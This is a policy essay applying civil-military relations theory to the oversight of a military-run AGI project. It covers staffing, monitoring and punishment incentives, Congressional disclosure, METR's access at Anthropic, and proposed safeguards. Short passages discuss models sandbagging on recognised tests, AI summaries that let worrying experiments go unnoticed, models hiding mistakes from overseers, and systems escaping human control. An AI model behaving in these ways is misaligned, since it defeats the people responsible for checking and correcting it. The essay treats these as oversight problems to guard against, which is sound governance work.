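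The staff would keep some connection to civilian society through their families. A spouse can pass on what the neighbors think about AI, but would not know if the project had begun doing something the neighbors would hate. If families moved to the site, as they did at Los Alamos, they would mostly meet other researchers' families.

Secrecy mainly stops information from leaving the project, so the public could not check whether researchers acted on its values, even if the researchers knew those values well. Rosa Brooks (2025) explains in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* that Janowitz feared this kind of isolation because an institution's needs can diverge from those of the society it serves. A few members of Congress with clearances could do some of the checking, but Janowitz wanted much broader contact than this oversight by specialists.

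### Career officers or civilians on fixed terms

The project could fill its 400 posts with career officers who stay for 20 years on average, or with civilian researchers who serve four-year terms. About 20 officers would leave each year, compared with 100 civilians. At those rates, 600 people would have worked on the project after ten years if it used officers, and 1,400 if it used civilians. If a person's knowledge stays sensitive for three years after they leave, about 60 former officers would hold sensitive knowledge at any time, compared with 300 former researchers. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would show the same tradeoff.

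| | Career officers | Civilians on four-year terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared values | An oath, military law and a service culture, with a risk of drifting from civilian opinion | Recent contact with civilian life, but mostly with the AI industry |
| Secrecy | About 60 people outside with current secrets | About 300 |
| Competence | Ten years' average experience of the project, but few officers with advanced AI skills to begin with | Up-to-date skills, but only two years' average experience of the project |

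Military careers make the competence problem worse. In *The Janowitz Citizen*, the Australian Army Research Centre observes that full-time soldiers tend to become generalists, while civilian specialists deepen their skills by working in different organizations. It suggests giving highly specialized work, such as cyber warfare, to part-time soldiers with civilian careers. But armies have found that part-time soldiers take a long time to get ready for war, so they fit poorly in a force that is "continuously prepared". Part-time staff at the AGI project would also leave every week knowing its secrets.

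There is some evidence that officers differ politically from civilians. Feaver and Kohn found in 2001 that American military leaders were more Republican and more conservative than the public. Jason Dempsey's later study of the Army found that senior officers still differed from civilians with similar demographic traits, while the lower ranks were close to the general population. Long service might have changed the senior officers' views, or people with those views might have been more likely to stay. Blankshain's primer warns against treating a count of Republican officers as evidence that military service made them Republican.

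Civilians on fixed terms have divided loyalties of another kind. Many will return to jobs at AI companies, and a researcher who expects to work for a company may go easy on it while in government. A three-year ban on AI work after they leave would reduce that temptation and protect the project's secrets, but the best researchers would probably turn the government job down unless they were paid well during the ban.

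Fixed terms seem better for the researchers who shape the model's behavior, because their values influence the model most and the military has few people who could replace them. Career staff are better for guarding the weights, since guards need less contact with the latest research and lower turnover would leave the project with fewer former guards to worry about.

### Would shared values produce obedience?

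Values are hard to measure, and researchers have sometimes misjudged how military life affects people. Janowitz describes an Air Force-funded study by Campbell and McCormack, who expected training to make cadets more authoritarian. After a year the cadets scored lower on the standard authoritarianism scale, and the researchers were tempted to blame the scale. Janowitz thought they had misunderstood the training, which taught aircrews to depend on one another.

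A survey of the AGI staff would be even harder to trust. People who know their employer monitors them will say that elected officials should have the final word, whether or not they believe it. They may also share the same values but disagree about how to apply them. Nearly everyone values privacy and safety, but that doesn't settle whether the model should search Americans' email for terrorist plots.

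Even if the staff shared the public's values, they might not obey the government. In a 2014 survey that Golby, Cohn and Feaver analyzed, 83 percent of civilians who had never served thought a civilian government should let the military take over running a war. Researchers with the same attitude might expect politicians to leave decisions about the model to them. Janowitz suspected that officers from a wider range of backgrounds could be less democratic in outlook, because they might treat service as a job and want more public recognition for it.

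Close ties to society can also lead soldiers to disobey. Zoltan Barany, who studied how armies respond to revolutions, found that conscripts drawn from a broad section of society are more reluctant to fire on protesters. Most people would welcome such disobedience, which Huntington's theory did little to encourage. Researchers with friends and family outside the project might similarly refuse to turn the model against the public, though their refusal would help only while the leader still needed them to operate it.

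AI researchers are also unrepresentative of society, even before vetting. They are unusually well educated and well paid, and many live in a few expensive cities. The traditional American officer corps was unrepresentative too, drawing heavily on native-born white Protestants from rural areas, especially in the South. But an army can broaden its recruitment and train the newcomers, while a project with 400 posts that demand rare skills has much less room to do so.

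It might be more practical to bring in ordinary citizens as reviewers than as staff. The government could choose 50 people by lot, as it chooses jurors, and give them clearances. They would examine the model's refusal policy and test results, then report to Congress on which risks they would accept. Vetting would skew this panel too, but its members would not need to know how to train a model.

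## Feaver: monitoring, punishment and the incentive to obey

Huntington and Janowitz both expected officers to obey because they believed in a professional ethic or in the values of the society around them. In *Armed Servants* (2003), Peter Feaver asked what keeps a military obedient when it would rather do something else. He used agency theory to argue that obedience depends heavily on whether civilians are likely to notice disobedience and punish it.

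Feaver's theory assumes little that is specific to soldiers, so it is easier to apply to an AGI project whose staff have no military tradition. But civilians might struggle to catch these staff ignoring an order, and might not dare to fire those they caught.

### The game

Feaver treats civil-military relations as a game with three moves:

1. Civilians delegate a task and decide how intrusively to monitor it.
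2. The military either works, meaning it does what civilians want, or shirks.
3. If civilians discover shirking, they decide whether to punish it.

Each side chooses according to what it expects the other to do. Most economic models of delegation assume that a principal will punish an agent who gets caught. Feaver dropped this assumption because armed forces have guns and public prestige, and attempts to punish them have set off many coups.

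Officers can work hard and still shirk in Feaver's sense. According to *Agency Theory*, an article on whether his model suits African democracies, they shirk whenever they pursue goals that civilians do not share. They also shirk if they take over decisions that civilians meant to make, even if they decide just as the civilians would have.

Honest advice is hard to distinguish from shirking. The article compares the military to a car mechanic, who knows what is wrong with the car and earns more from an expensive repair. Officers can likewise exaggerate the cost of a mission they want to avoid. A project team that disliked a safeguard could report that building it would take nine months when three would be enough, and a secretary who had never trained a model would have little basis for disputing the estimate.

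Feaver lists six ways for civilians to keep control of what they delegate. The right-hand column suggests equivalents for the project.

| Tool | In the armed forces | In the project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrower delegation | Civilians set the rules of engagement | The secretary approves each large training run |
| Incentives | Lighter supervision for a military that cooperates | Fewer approvals for a team with an honest record |
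| Screening | Rules on who may join and rise | Careful choice of the director and senior researchers |
| "Fire alarms" | Journalists, think tanks and rival services | Outside scientists with clearances, since the press would see little |
| "Police patrols" | Audits, required reports and hearings | Inspectors who run their own tests on the model |
| Withdrawal of authority | Giving the job to another agency | Moving the weights to another department |

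Civilians can punish shirking with closer supervision, budget cuts, dismissal, military justice or informal measures such as a private rebuke. Some of these would be weak in the project, because military law mostly does not apply to civilian engineers and a dismissed researcher could get a better-paid job at an AI company.

Intrusive monitoring also takes up officials' time and can make advice worse. Blankshain reports Risa Brooks's finding that civilian leaders distrusted the military during the planning for postwar Iraq in 2003 and supervised it tightly. This kept the military obedient but cut short the discussion that good planning needed.

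### When obedience pays

Sulmasy and Yoo (2007), in *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military*, set out Feaver's condition for obedience in words. In simplified form, an agent works when

**detection probability × punishment probability × penalty > gain from shirking**

The punishment probability is the chance that civilians punish shirking once they have found it. The whole left side is the expected penalty.

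Suppose the secretary orders the project to stop training for two months while inspectors test the model. The team leaders think the pause is a waste and could keep training under another name, which would gain them 4 in invented units. If they are caught, there is an 80 percent chance that the secretary will impose a penalty of 10. They do better by obeying only if the chance of being caught is above 50 percent, because at 50 percent the expected penalty (0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4) equals the gain.

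| Situation | Detection | Punishment once caught | Expected penalty | Gain from shirking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break-even | 50% | 80% | 4.0 | 4 |
| Secrecy hides the work | 20% | 80% | 1.6 | 4 |
| Staff are irreplaceable | 100% | 20% | 2.0 | 4 |
| Both | 20% | 20% | 0.4 | 4 |

If secrecy cuts the chance of detection to 20 percent, because few outsiders can see the work and fewer can judge it, the expected penalty is only 1.6 and shirking is the better option. If the staff are irreplaceable, the secretary may be only 20 percent likely to punish them, and the expected penalty is then 2 even if detection is certain.

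More inspectors would help with disobedience hidden by secrecy, but not with irreplaceable staff, whom the secretary already catches every time. To deter them, the government needs other people who could take over their work. A harsher penalty might not help either, because a secretary who hesitates to fire a star researcher will hesitate even more to prosecute one. If doubling the penalty to 20 halves the chance of punishment to 10 percent, the expected penalty is still 2.

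The expected penalty can never exceed the penalty itself, so the threat of punishment in this example could not deter anyone whose gain from shirking was more than 10. A researcher who hopes to prevent human extinction may value disobedience far more than a career. Fear of punishment would not stop such a person, but monitoring could still help civilians do so in time.

Feaver also discusses the problem of choosing agents. He thinks it plausible that the kind of person who does well in battle is hard to supervise. AGI research may have a similar problem, since people with strong convictions about the technology are especially likely to devote their lives to it.

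### What the American cases showed

Feaver tested the theory mainly on the United States during and after the Cold War. Huntington had predicted that American society would have to become more conservative to sustain the military it needed against the Soviet Union. *Agency Theory* recounts that the Cold War years instead brought the civil rights movement and a large expansion of individual rights, and that the United States still prevailed.

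*Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens 2003) summarizes Feaver's finding that civilians regularly intruded into military matters and that officers mostly obeyed, even though the two groups often wanted different things. Feaver argues that officers obeyed because civilians could monitor them fairly easily and because they expected punishment if they shirked. Officers had seen President Truman, who was unpopular, fire General Douglas MacArthur, a war hero, for publicly opposing the decision to fight a limited war in Korea. MacArthur later denied that soldiers owed their primary loyalty to "those who temporarily exercise the authority of the Executive Branch".

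In the 1990s civilians still monitored closely, but the military shirked more. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, opposed intervention in Bosnia in a *New York Times* interview and an article while civilians were still debating it. When President Clinton tried to let gay people serve openly, officers lobbied Congress and leaked warnings of mass resignations to the press. Clinton settled for "Don't Ask, Don't Tell", which let them serve only if they kept their sexuality secret. Sulmasy and Yoo argue that civilians had plenty of information, and even chose individual bombing targets in the 1999 Kosovo war. But Clinton's standing with the military was too weak for him to punish a popular general.

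MacArthur and Powell both acted in public, so detection was certain and only the chance of punishment differed. Bessner and Lorber (2012) therefore compare them in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* to work out when civilians punish insubordination. In the project, a famous scientist could be as hard to punish as Powell was, and harder still if nobody else understood the model as well.

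The American record fits Feaver's theory but is not a strong test of it. Powell opposed intervention in Bosnia before anyone had ordered it, and Sulmasy and Yoo accept that an expert whose advice changes a decision may not have shirked. Owens contradicts himself about the 1990s, writing both that civilians monitored the military intrusively and that there was "practically no civilian oversight" under Clinton. Feaver's explanation depends on the monitoring having been intrusive.

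The political scientist Michael Desch offered a rival explanation of the same history. He argued that civilian control is weakest when a country faces little external threat, which would account for the trouble after the Soviet collapse. If he is right, the threat from China in an AGI race should itself make the project easier to control. On Feaver's view, the threat would help only if it brought the staff's wishes closer to the government's or made shirking riskier.

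Civilians can fail to get the policy they wanted even when the military does not shirk. Hunt Friend and Weiner (2022) studied policy on cyber operations and President Obama's attempt to change nuclear policy. In both cases, civilian leaders had credible experts outside the military but eventually adopted the military's preferences over the president's original ones. A president might likewise learn everything the project knew from an independent team of AI experts and still lack the confidence to overrule the project.

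### Several principals

Feaver's basic game has one civilian principal, but the president and Congress are separate principals, and courts can overrule both. In the example above, suppose a team leader's friends in the Senate protect the team, and the secretary's chance of punishing it falls from 80 to 40 percent. Even if detection were certain, the team would then do equally well by obeying or disobeying.

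Sulmasy and Yoo apply this idea to military lawyers after the September 11 attacks. President Bush had decided that the Geneva Conventions did not cover the conflict with al Qaeda and that special military commissions would try terrorism suspects. According to press reports, some lawyers who disagreed lobbied Congress and secretly urged private attorneys to sue on behalf of detainees at Guantanamo Bay. Other military lawyers argued that customary international law bound the president anyway. Sulmasy and Yoo interpret the lawyers' actions as an attempt to add principals and so make punishment less likely.

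Yoo was not neutral, since he had advised the Bush administration on these policies at the Justice Department. The Supreme Court held in 2006 that the commissions violated the Geneva Conventions, so the lawyers had a better claim to be upholding the law than "shirking" suggests. Their conduct counts as shirking only if the president is the sole legitimate principal. Congress, the second principal they appealed to, authorized the commissions later that year, so the lawyers did not get the policy they wanted.

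Wood (2026) argues that the armed services stay independent because civilians find it hard to monitor them directly and because the services can play several principals against each other. *More Is Not Always Better* (Harnly, 2021) tested the second reason against three Air Force disputes and found that divided principals did not reliably give the service more freedom.

In one dispute, the Air Force wanted to retire the A-10, an aging attack aircraft, to save an estimated $4.2 billion, and President Obama agreed. Members of Congress with A-10 bases in their states objected, and Congress passed laws that kept the planes. The president's support was not enough because Congress controlled the money. In another dispute, the Air Force and most of Congress opposed a separate Space Force until President Trump won Congress over. The Air Force lost, but the law was vague enough to leave it considerable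 freedom in setting up the new service.

Harnly concludes that a policy constrains the military most when it is specific, immediate, lasting and enforceable. Congress could write such a law for the project, for instance by forbidding any training run above a certain size without congressional approval. Enforcing it would be harder than with the A-10, because airplanes are easy to count, while an inspector would need access to the project's computers to know what was running on them.

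Secrecy can also let an agency and one principal exclude the other principals. Gibson's *Multiple Principals and The (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight* (2017) describes how Congress and President Ford strengthened oversight of the intelligence agencies after abuses under Nixon. About a decade later, in the Iran-Contra affair, Reagan administration officials bypassed the new system by secretly selling arms to Iran and using the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua.

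Principals can also benefit from having several agents. Feaver counts the Pentagon's civilian staff as an extension of the principal, but Alves Pimenta (2023), in *How Do We Watch the Watchers?*, treats them as a second agent. He finds healthier civil-military relations in France and the United States, where civilian officials balance the military, than in Brazil, where officers dominate the defense ministry. Officials supervising the project would also need supervision, but they could report what the engineers left out.

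Sulmasy and Yoo similarly argue that the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 weakened civilian control because it strengthened the Joint Chiefs at the expense of the separate services, leaving presidents with a single military view. In the AGI project, a president could avoid this by having two teams test the model and report separately.

### The right to be wrong

Feaver's theory explains when the military will obey. He also has an argument for why it should, which he sums up as "In a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong." It rests on three premises:

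- Citizens are entitled to decide which risks their country takes, and they do so through the people they elect.
- Experts may know more about the consequences of a decision, but this gives them no special right to decide how much those consequences matter.
- Voters can remove a leader who chooses badly. They cannot remove a general.

Officers should therefore argue as hard as they like before a decision and carry it out faithfully afterwards. Feaver holds that even "foolish working", or carrying out a bad decision, serves the republic better than "enlightened shirking", or evading a decision for good reasons.

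The third premise holds only if there is another election in which voters can correct the mistake. It can still hold when the harm is irreversible. No later government can bring back people killed in a war, yet Feaver thinks civilians have the right to start even foolish wars. If a president published the model weights, nobody could recall the copies, but voters could still remove the president at the next election.

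A decision that might end voters' power to correct mistakes is a harder case. Suppose the president lawfully orders the project to deploy a system, and the staff estimate a 10 percent chance that it will permanently escape human control. If it does, voters will never be able to hold the president accountable for the mistake.

This doesn't mean the staff should have a veto. Their estimate could be wrong, and if they could block an order by giving a high enough one, they would have the same reason to exaggerate as the mechanic. Refusing could be irreversible too, if a rival deployed first and gained a lasting advantage. Weighing a 10 percent chance of disaster against the danger of losing to China is still a political judgment.

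But Feaver's premises allow more than one civilian to share the judgment. Congress is also elected, and before any irreversible step it could require its own leaders' consent, a short waiting period and a written risk estimate from the staff. The staff would still have to obey, and one person's mistake would be less likely to become permanent. A waiting period could be harmful in an emergency, so this works best for deployments the project can plan in advance.

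Resignation seems to offer a compromise between obeying an order and vetoing it. *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* (*Strategic Studies Quarterly*, 2015) describes Jim Golby's search for real cases in which an officer ought to resign over a policy. Golby could not find a plausible one, and he feared that a habit of resigning would destroy civilians' trust in military advice. An order to deploy a system that might escape control could be such a case. But a researcher who left a classified project could not legally tell the public why, so the resignation would warn only people who already knew the reason.

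Lawful orders can also be abusive. Parsons, a critic of strict obedience, argues that officers have a duty to protect society from elected leaders who would misuse the military for partisan ends. A reply in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, objects that officers are not equipped for this by their oath or their training. Maurer (2025) considers commanders who defy an apparently lawful order that threatens Americans' constitutional liberties, and finds that civil-military theory and military criminal law offer no way to avoid the conflict between obeying the order and protecting those liberties.

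The reply to Parsons is persuasive about ordinary policy, and engineers would have even less preparation than officers. But civilians' right to be wrong comes from the voters, so it cannot justify using the project to keep a president in office against the voters' will. An engineer who refused to help with that would not be replacing the public's judgment with their own.

### Norms or incentives?

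Many scholars object that officers obey mainly because they believe they should. An American general who disagrees with the president does not usually start by estimating the chance of getting caught. The sociologist Max Weber thought self-interest was the weakest motive for obedience unless ideals and a belief in the ruler's legitimacy supported it. Blankshain reports that Lindsay Cohn, drawing on Weber, expects civilian control to be firmest where monitoring and punishment are combined with a culture of subordination, competent civilians, and similar preferences among civilians and officers.

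Feaver replies in *Armed Servants* that his model already allows for norms. Officers want honor as well as autonomy and particular policies, and an officer who thinks disobedience dishonorable gains less from it. In the example of the secret training run, suppose disobeying would trouble the team leaders' consciences enough to reduce their net gain from 4 to 1. The expected penalty of 1.6 would then be enough to keep them obedient.

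This is mathematically consistent, but it makes the theory harder to test. If officers obey when punishment is unlikely, Feaver can say they must have valued honor highly. That explanation is informative only if researchers can measure honor separately. *Principled Agents* (2017) takes a step in this direction by adding to agency theory the culture of each armed service, which researchers can study before a dispute begins.

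Feaver also relies on the military's willingness to accept punishment, a norm that he cannot easily treat as one more preference. Civilians cannot overpower an army, so they can punish it only if it lets them. He considers this willingness a precondition of the theory and doubts that the model applies unchanged to countries that lack it. If AGI ever became powerful enough for its operators to defy the government, the government could likewise punish them only with their consent.

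Feaver has since moved further toward his critics. In his 2025 retrospective, he judged himself "right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice". He wrote that thirty years of American experience had shown the importance of norms, and that civilians' right to be wrong strains military professionalism. He now wants scholars to work on strengthening the norms that create day-to-day trust between soldiers and civilians.

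Those norms cover a lot of conduct that the law does not. In *Defining the Civil Military Relations Norm in American National Security Law*, Maurer (2026) distinguishes breaking a norm from criminal disobedience and considers both critical threats to civilian authority. A project manager who padded every estimate the secretary asked for might have broken no law, while one who ignored a direct order might face charges or dismissal.

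Even long-established norms can be vague. Feaver and Kohn (2021), in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, observe that most generals and admirals support civilian control but have thought little about how it works. The project's staff would have far fewer established norms to draw on, so they would learn what to expect largely from early disputes. If a president didn't punish a star researcher for defying an order in the first year, later presidents would find it harder to punish the next researcher who defied one.

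## What civilian overseers can know about a classified AI program

The expertise gap is the difference between what a program's managers and its civilian overseers know and can judge. It matters for obedience because, on Feaver's theory, people who expect nobody to notice have less reason to do as they are told. A secretary overseeing the project could be in the dark in three ways:

- Nobody tells the secretary that the project has begun training a larger model.
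- The secretary sees the test results but cannot judge whether they are alarming.
- The secretary understands the results but cannot check that they are accurate and complete.

A longer briefing does little for a senator who lacks the technical knowledge to interpret it. But even a senator with a doctorate in machine learning cannot ask about a program that nobody has mentioned, so lack of expertise and lack of disclosure need separate remedies.

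### What Congress learns about secret programs

The Pentagon runs some of its most sensitive work as special access programs, which are more tightly restricted than an ordinary clearance would make them. They depend on compartmentalization, which gives each person only the secrets their task requires. A guard at the project's data center, for example, would not learn what the model could do.

Congress has a legal right to some information about these programs. The U.S. Code's *Special access programs* section requires the secretary of defense to report on them to Congress by March 1 each year. The report gives the total budget request and, for each program, a brief description, the major milestones and the cost so far. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes federal law, no program may start until 30 days after notice reaches the Armed Services and Appropriations Committees of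 both houses and their defense subcommittees. So at least some members would know that the AGI project existed, whereas in the 1940s most of Congress paid for the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was.

If including something in the report would harm national security, the U.S. Code lets the defense secretary leave it out and tell only the chair and senior minority member of each committee, about a dozen people in a Congress of 535. Moving the project to the Energy Department might not change much, because the U.S. Code lets the head of its nuclear weapons agency limit disclosure to the same committee leaders.

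Even fewer people may be told about covert action. If the project's model secretly sabotaged a Chinese data center, the president could at first notify only the "Gang of Eight", made up of the party leaders in both houses and the leaders of the two intelligence committees.

Restricted briefings also make it harder for overseers to judge what they are told. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, learned in such a briefing about a secret NSA surveillance program that bypassed the usual warrants. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that, because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer, he felt unable to evaluate the program fully.

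A senator could have the same trouble with the project's annual entry. Suppose it lists $40 billion in spending and an "automated researcher" milestone reached in May. That would satisfy the requirement for costs and milestones, but the senator would still not know whether the model had tried to deceive its testers.

### The competence-control trade-off

A government could depend less on experts whose work it does not understand, but it would then lose the benefit of their knowledge. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that no government can maximize both private competence and state control. Highly skilled developers are hard to supervise, and strict supervision reduces the independence that makes them useful.

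In their theory, two pressures determine what a government does. Rapid technological change favors competence, because officials fall behind private experts. Strong geopolitical competition favors control, because the state becomes less tolerant of companies with their own priorities, such as selling to its rivals. The combination of the two leads to one of four modes of control:

| Mode | What the government does | Technological change | Geopolitical competition | When the US used it |
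| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collaborative capacity-building | Pools its resources with private experts | Moderate | Moderate | 1990s |
| Soft regulation | Encourages voluntary codes and enforces little | Strong | Moderate | 2000s to mid-2010s |
| Centralized capacity-building | Builds its own expertise so that it can do without companies | Moderate | Strong | Mid to late 2010s |
| Hard regulation | Buys from companies under binding rules with penalties | Strong | Strong | Early 2020s |

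The last column comes from Johansen and Kruck's history of American autonomous weapons. The first three modes each left officials dissatisfied, and Johansen and Kruck consider it too early to judge hard regulation. In the soft regulation period, the Army treated Boeing almost as a partner in Future Combat Systems, a plan for networked crewed and uncrewed vehicles. Pentagon leaders struggled to oversee the company, partly because the government's workforce was weaker than Boeing's, and the program was cancelled.

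By the mid-2010s, American military spending had fallen from about seven times China's to 3.7 times. The Pentagon put more money into its own laboratories and in 2018 opened a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The results disappointed many people, who blamed resistance to change and a lack of expertise among staff. Companies were better at attracting talent. In the early 2020s, the government went back to buying heavily from companies, now with stricter testing and lists of approved drones. It also banned the export of advanced AI chips to China.

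Party politics explains these shifts less well. Soft regulation continued from George W. Bush into Obama's first term, and the in-house effort began under Obama and peaked under Trump.

The study's weakest point is that it describes technological change in the late 2010s as moderate. Johansen and Kruck base this partly on a plateau in AI patents. They also treat a 3.4-month doubling time for training compute as a sign of rapid change in the early 2020s, but OpenAI had reported the same rate in 2018 for the years since 2012. If change was already rapid, their theory should have predicted hard regulation. The Pentagon's trouble hiring experts is evidence that holds whether change was moderate or rapid.

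### Bringing the experts in-house

Technological change and competition with China are both strong in 2026, so the theory predicts hard regulation. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, but in September it signed an accord that relied on voluntary commitments. This shift fits Johansen and Kruck's expectation that no mode will last.

A military-run project that hired the experts itself would be building capacity centrally while the technology was changing quickly. Supporters could say that the Pentagon's earlier attempt failed because it lacked good researchers, and that this project would hire the best ones. That is a fair answer, and hiring them would probably make the project more competent than the Pentagon's laboratories were.

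Bringing AI researchers into a military project would let the secretary of defense give them orders, but the secretary would still find their work hard to judge. Congress might be worse off, because experts who could once have advised it would now work for the project and be bound to secrecy. Experts who stayed outside would gradually lose touch with the most advanced work.

The researchers' skills might also suffer at a closed site, where they would have a single customer. Johansen and Kruck warn that heavy state involvement could make AI companies less inventive, since these companies are valuable partly because they differ from defense contractors with a single customer.

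### What METR could see at Anthropic

Anthropic's secrets are commercial, but its dealings with outside evaluators in 2026 illustrate all three problems. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had written in February. Part of the company's case rested on a survey about use of its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. A legislator without METR's expertise might have accepted the report's conclusion.

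The main limitation in October was the lack of independent evidence to check the facts. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report, so they could criticize its reasoning but not verify its factual claims. Anthropic also had the right to veto their review, though it published the review without redactions.

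METR had far more access for an assessment it released on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

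METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) made its conclusion public, but it explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it, so other experts might have interpreted it differently if they had been able to see it.

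Access also changed what METR knew about Anthropic's earlier statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

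A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full assessment. On December 4, White refused on the company's behalf and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair, Byrne, replied the same day that commercial secrecy justified not publishing the report, but not withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

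Evaluators at a classified project could face prison for revealing what they saw, and officials might bar them from even saying they had left something out. But Congress would be in a stronger position than Byrne's committee, because it could refuse to fund the project until it got an answer.

### When AI systems do the research

Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. As AI takes on more of the research, staff delegate to AI systems, which adds a link to the chain of delegation. The director may then depend on those systems much as the secretary depends on the director.

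Suppose the project's AI runs 3,000 experiments overnight and writes a two-page summary. The staff have time to examine 30 experiments chosen at random. If 15 of the 3,000 contain something worrying, the chance that the staff see any of them is only about 14 percent. The director could then honestly but wrongly assure Congress that everything was fine, and threatening to punish the director for lying would not prevent this.

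Testing the AI directly may also mislead overseers. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warns that a model may recognize a test and deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. Small Wars Journal's *Epistemic Delegation* (2026) describes a related problem with AI that helps pick military targets, where overseers may learn which target a system identified but be unable to find out how it weighed the data. The more an armed force relies on such a system, the harder the system becomes to restrict or replace.

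Faster research also makes yearly reporting less useful. If progress doubles in speed, each annual report covers as much change as two years used to bring. Congress would need a report every six months to stay as current as before.

AI systems are easier to inspect than people in some ways. The project can record everything they write, and an inspector can ask a copy of the model the same question a thousand times, which isn't possible with a human officer. Overseers could also use a different AI to search the records for problems. They should avoid using the project's own model, because it might repeat its mistakes or hide them.

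### Haven't generals always known more than ministers?

One could object that ministers have never known as much about artillery or submarines as the officers who advise them, and democracies have controlled their armed forces anyway. In arguing for civilian control, Feaver even assumes that the experts know more. A minister only has to choose which goals to pursue and which risks to accept, and can do that without knowing how to aim a gun.

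Ministers have had help judging military advice. Retired generals can explain what serving generals leave out, rival services criticize each other's plans, and a lost battle is hard to hide. A military-run AGI project would have few retired researchers at first and perhaps no rival. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that many or even most employees of the leading AI companies might end up working for it. A dangerous flaw in the model might also go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

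An AI model may be easier to oversee than a war plan in one respect, because outsiders with access can test the model, while nobody can try out a war plan without a war. The objection is therefore weakest where the government chooses to keep overseers uninformed or to stop them from checking, since Congress can change both by law.

### Which remedies close which gap

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts on AI safety and governance and designed a set of safeguards for a government-run AGI project. The table compares three of these safeguards with two other remedies.

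| Remedy | Helps overseers learn of problems | Helps them judge | Helps them check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert board with binding authority | Yes, but mainly the board itself | Yes, if it has the right members | Yes, if it uses its access |
| Dissent channel | Yes, if staff trust it | Partly, because the dissenter explains the problem | Very little |
| Internal audit | Partly | Partly | Yes |
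| Direct access to researchers | Yes | Partly | A little, by comparing accounts |
| Cleared technical staff for Congress | Very little | Yes | Only if they can run tests |

The board is the most ambitious of these. Congress would give a civilian-led group of technical experts the power to approve or block the training of much larger models and the use of new models for research. Before each major step, the project's staff would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve it. Members would have the same access to data centers, information and people that on-site contractors have.

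Hastings-Woodhouse models appointments to the AGI board on those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The department must respond to the safety board's recommendations but can reject them, so the AGI board would be much stronger.

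Choosing the board's members would be difficult. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk, and those who had were more worried. She would select members for their knowledge of these risks. That is sensible, but it would tend to produce a more worried board than selecting from AI researchers in general. Limits on party membership would not balance members' views on these risks.

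Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to decide only whether a step is technically safe and to leave strategy to others, though she concedes that there is no clear line between the two. How much risk to accept is a political choice, so it would be better to let the president overrule the board in writing, with immediate notice to congressional leaders. Elected officials would keep the right to be wrong, and there would be a record that they had been warned.

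A dissent channel would let staff raise concerns outside their chain of command. It would be modeled on a Nuclear Regulatory Commission process in which a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection and the employee can appeal. A surrogate can present the case to keep the employee anonymous. Compartmentalization would weaken this anonymity, because if only six people know about an experiment, their manager can probably guess who complained. The law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove for a risk that experts dispute. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

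For emergencies, she would copy CRITIC, a government system for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But her list of who should receive reports of dangerous capabilities includes only the board, executive branch officials and the project's own audit and risk teams, so Congress would need to add itself.

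Internal audits are the best way for overseers to check on the program. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a specialized audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. The auditors would look for ways the project's safety methods could fail, while a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. The Pentagon's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year through the secretary, but probably lacks the necessary AI expertise.

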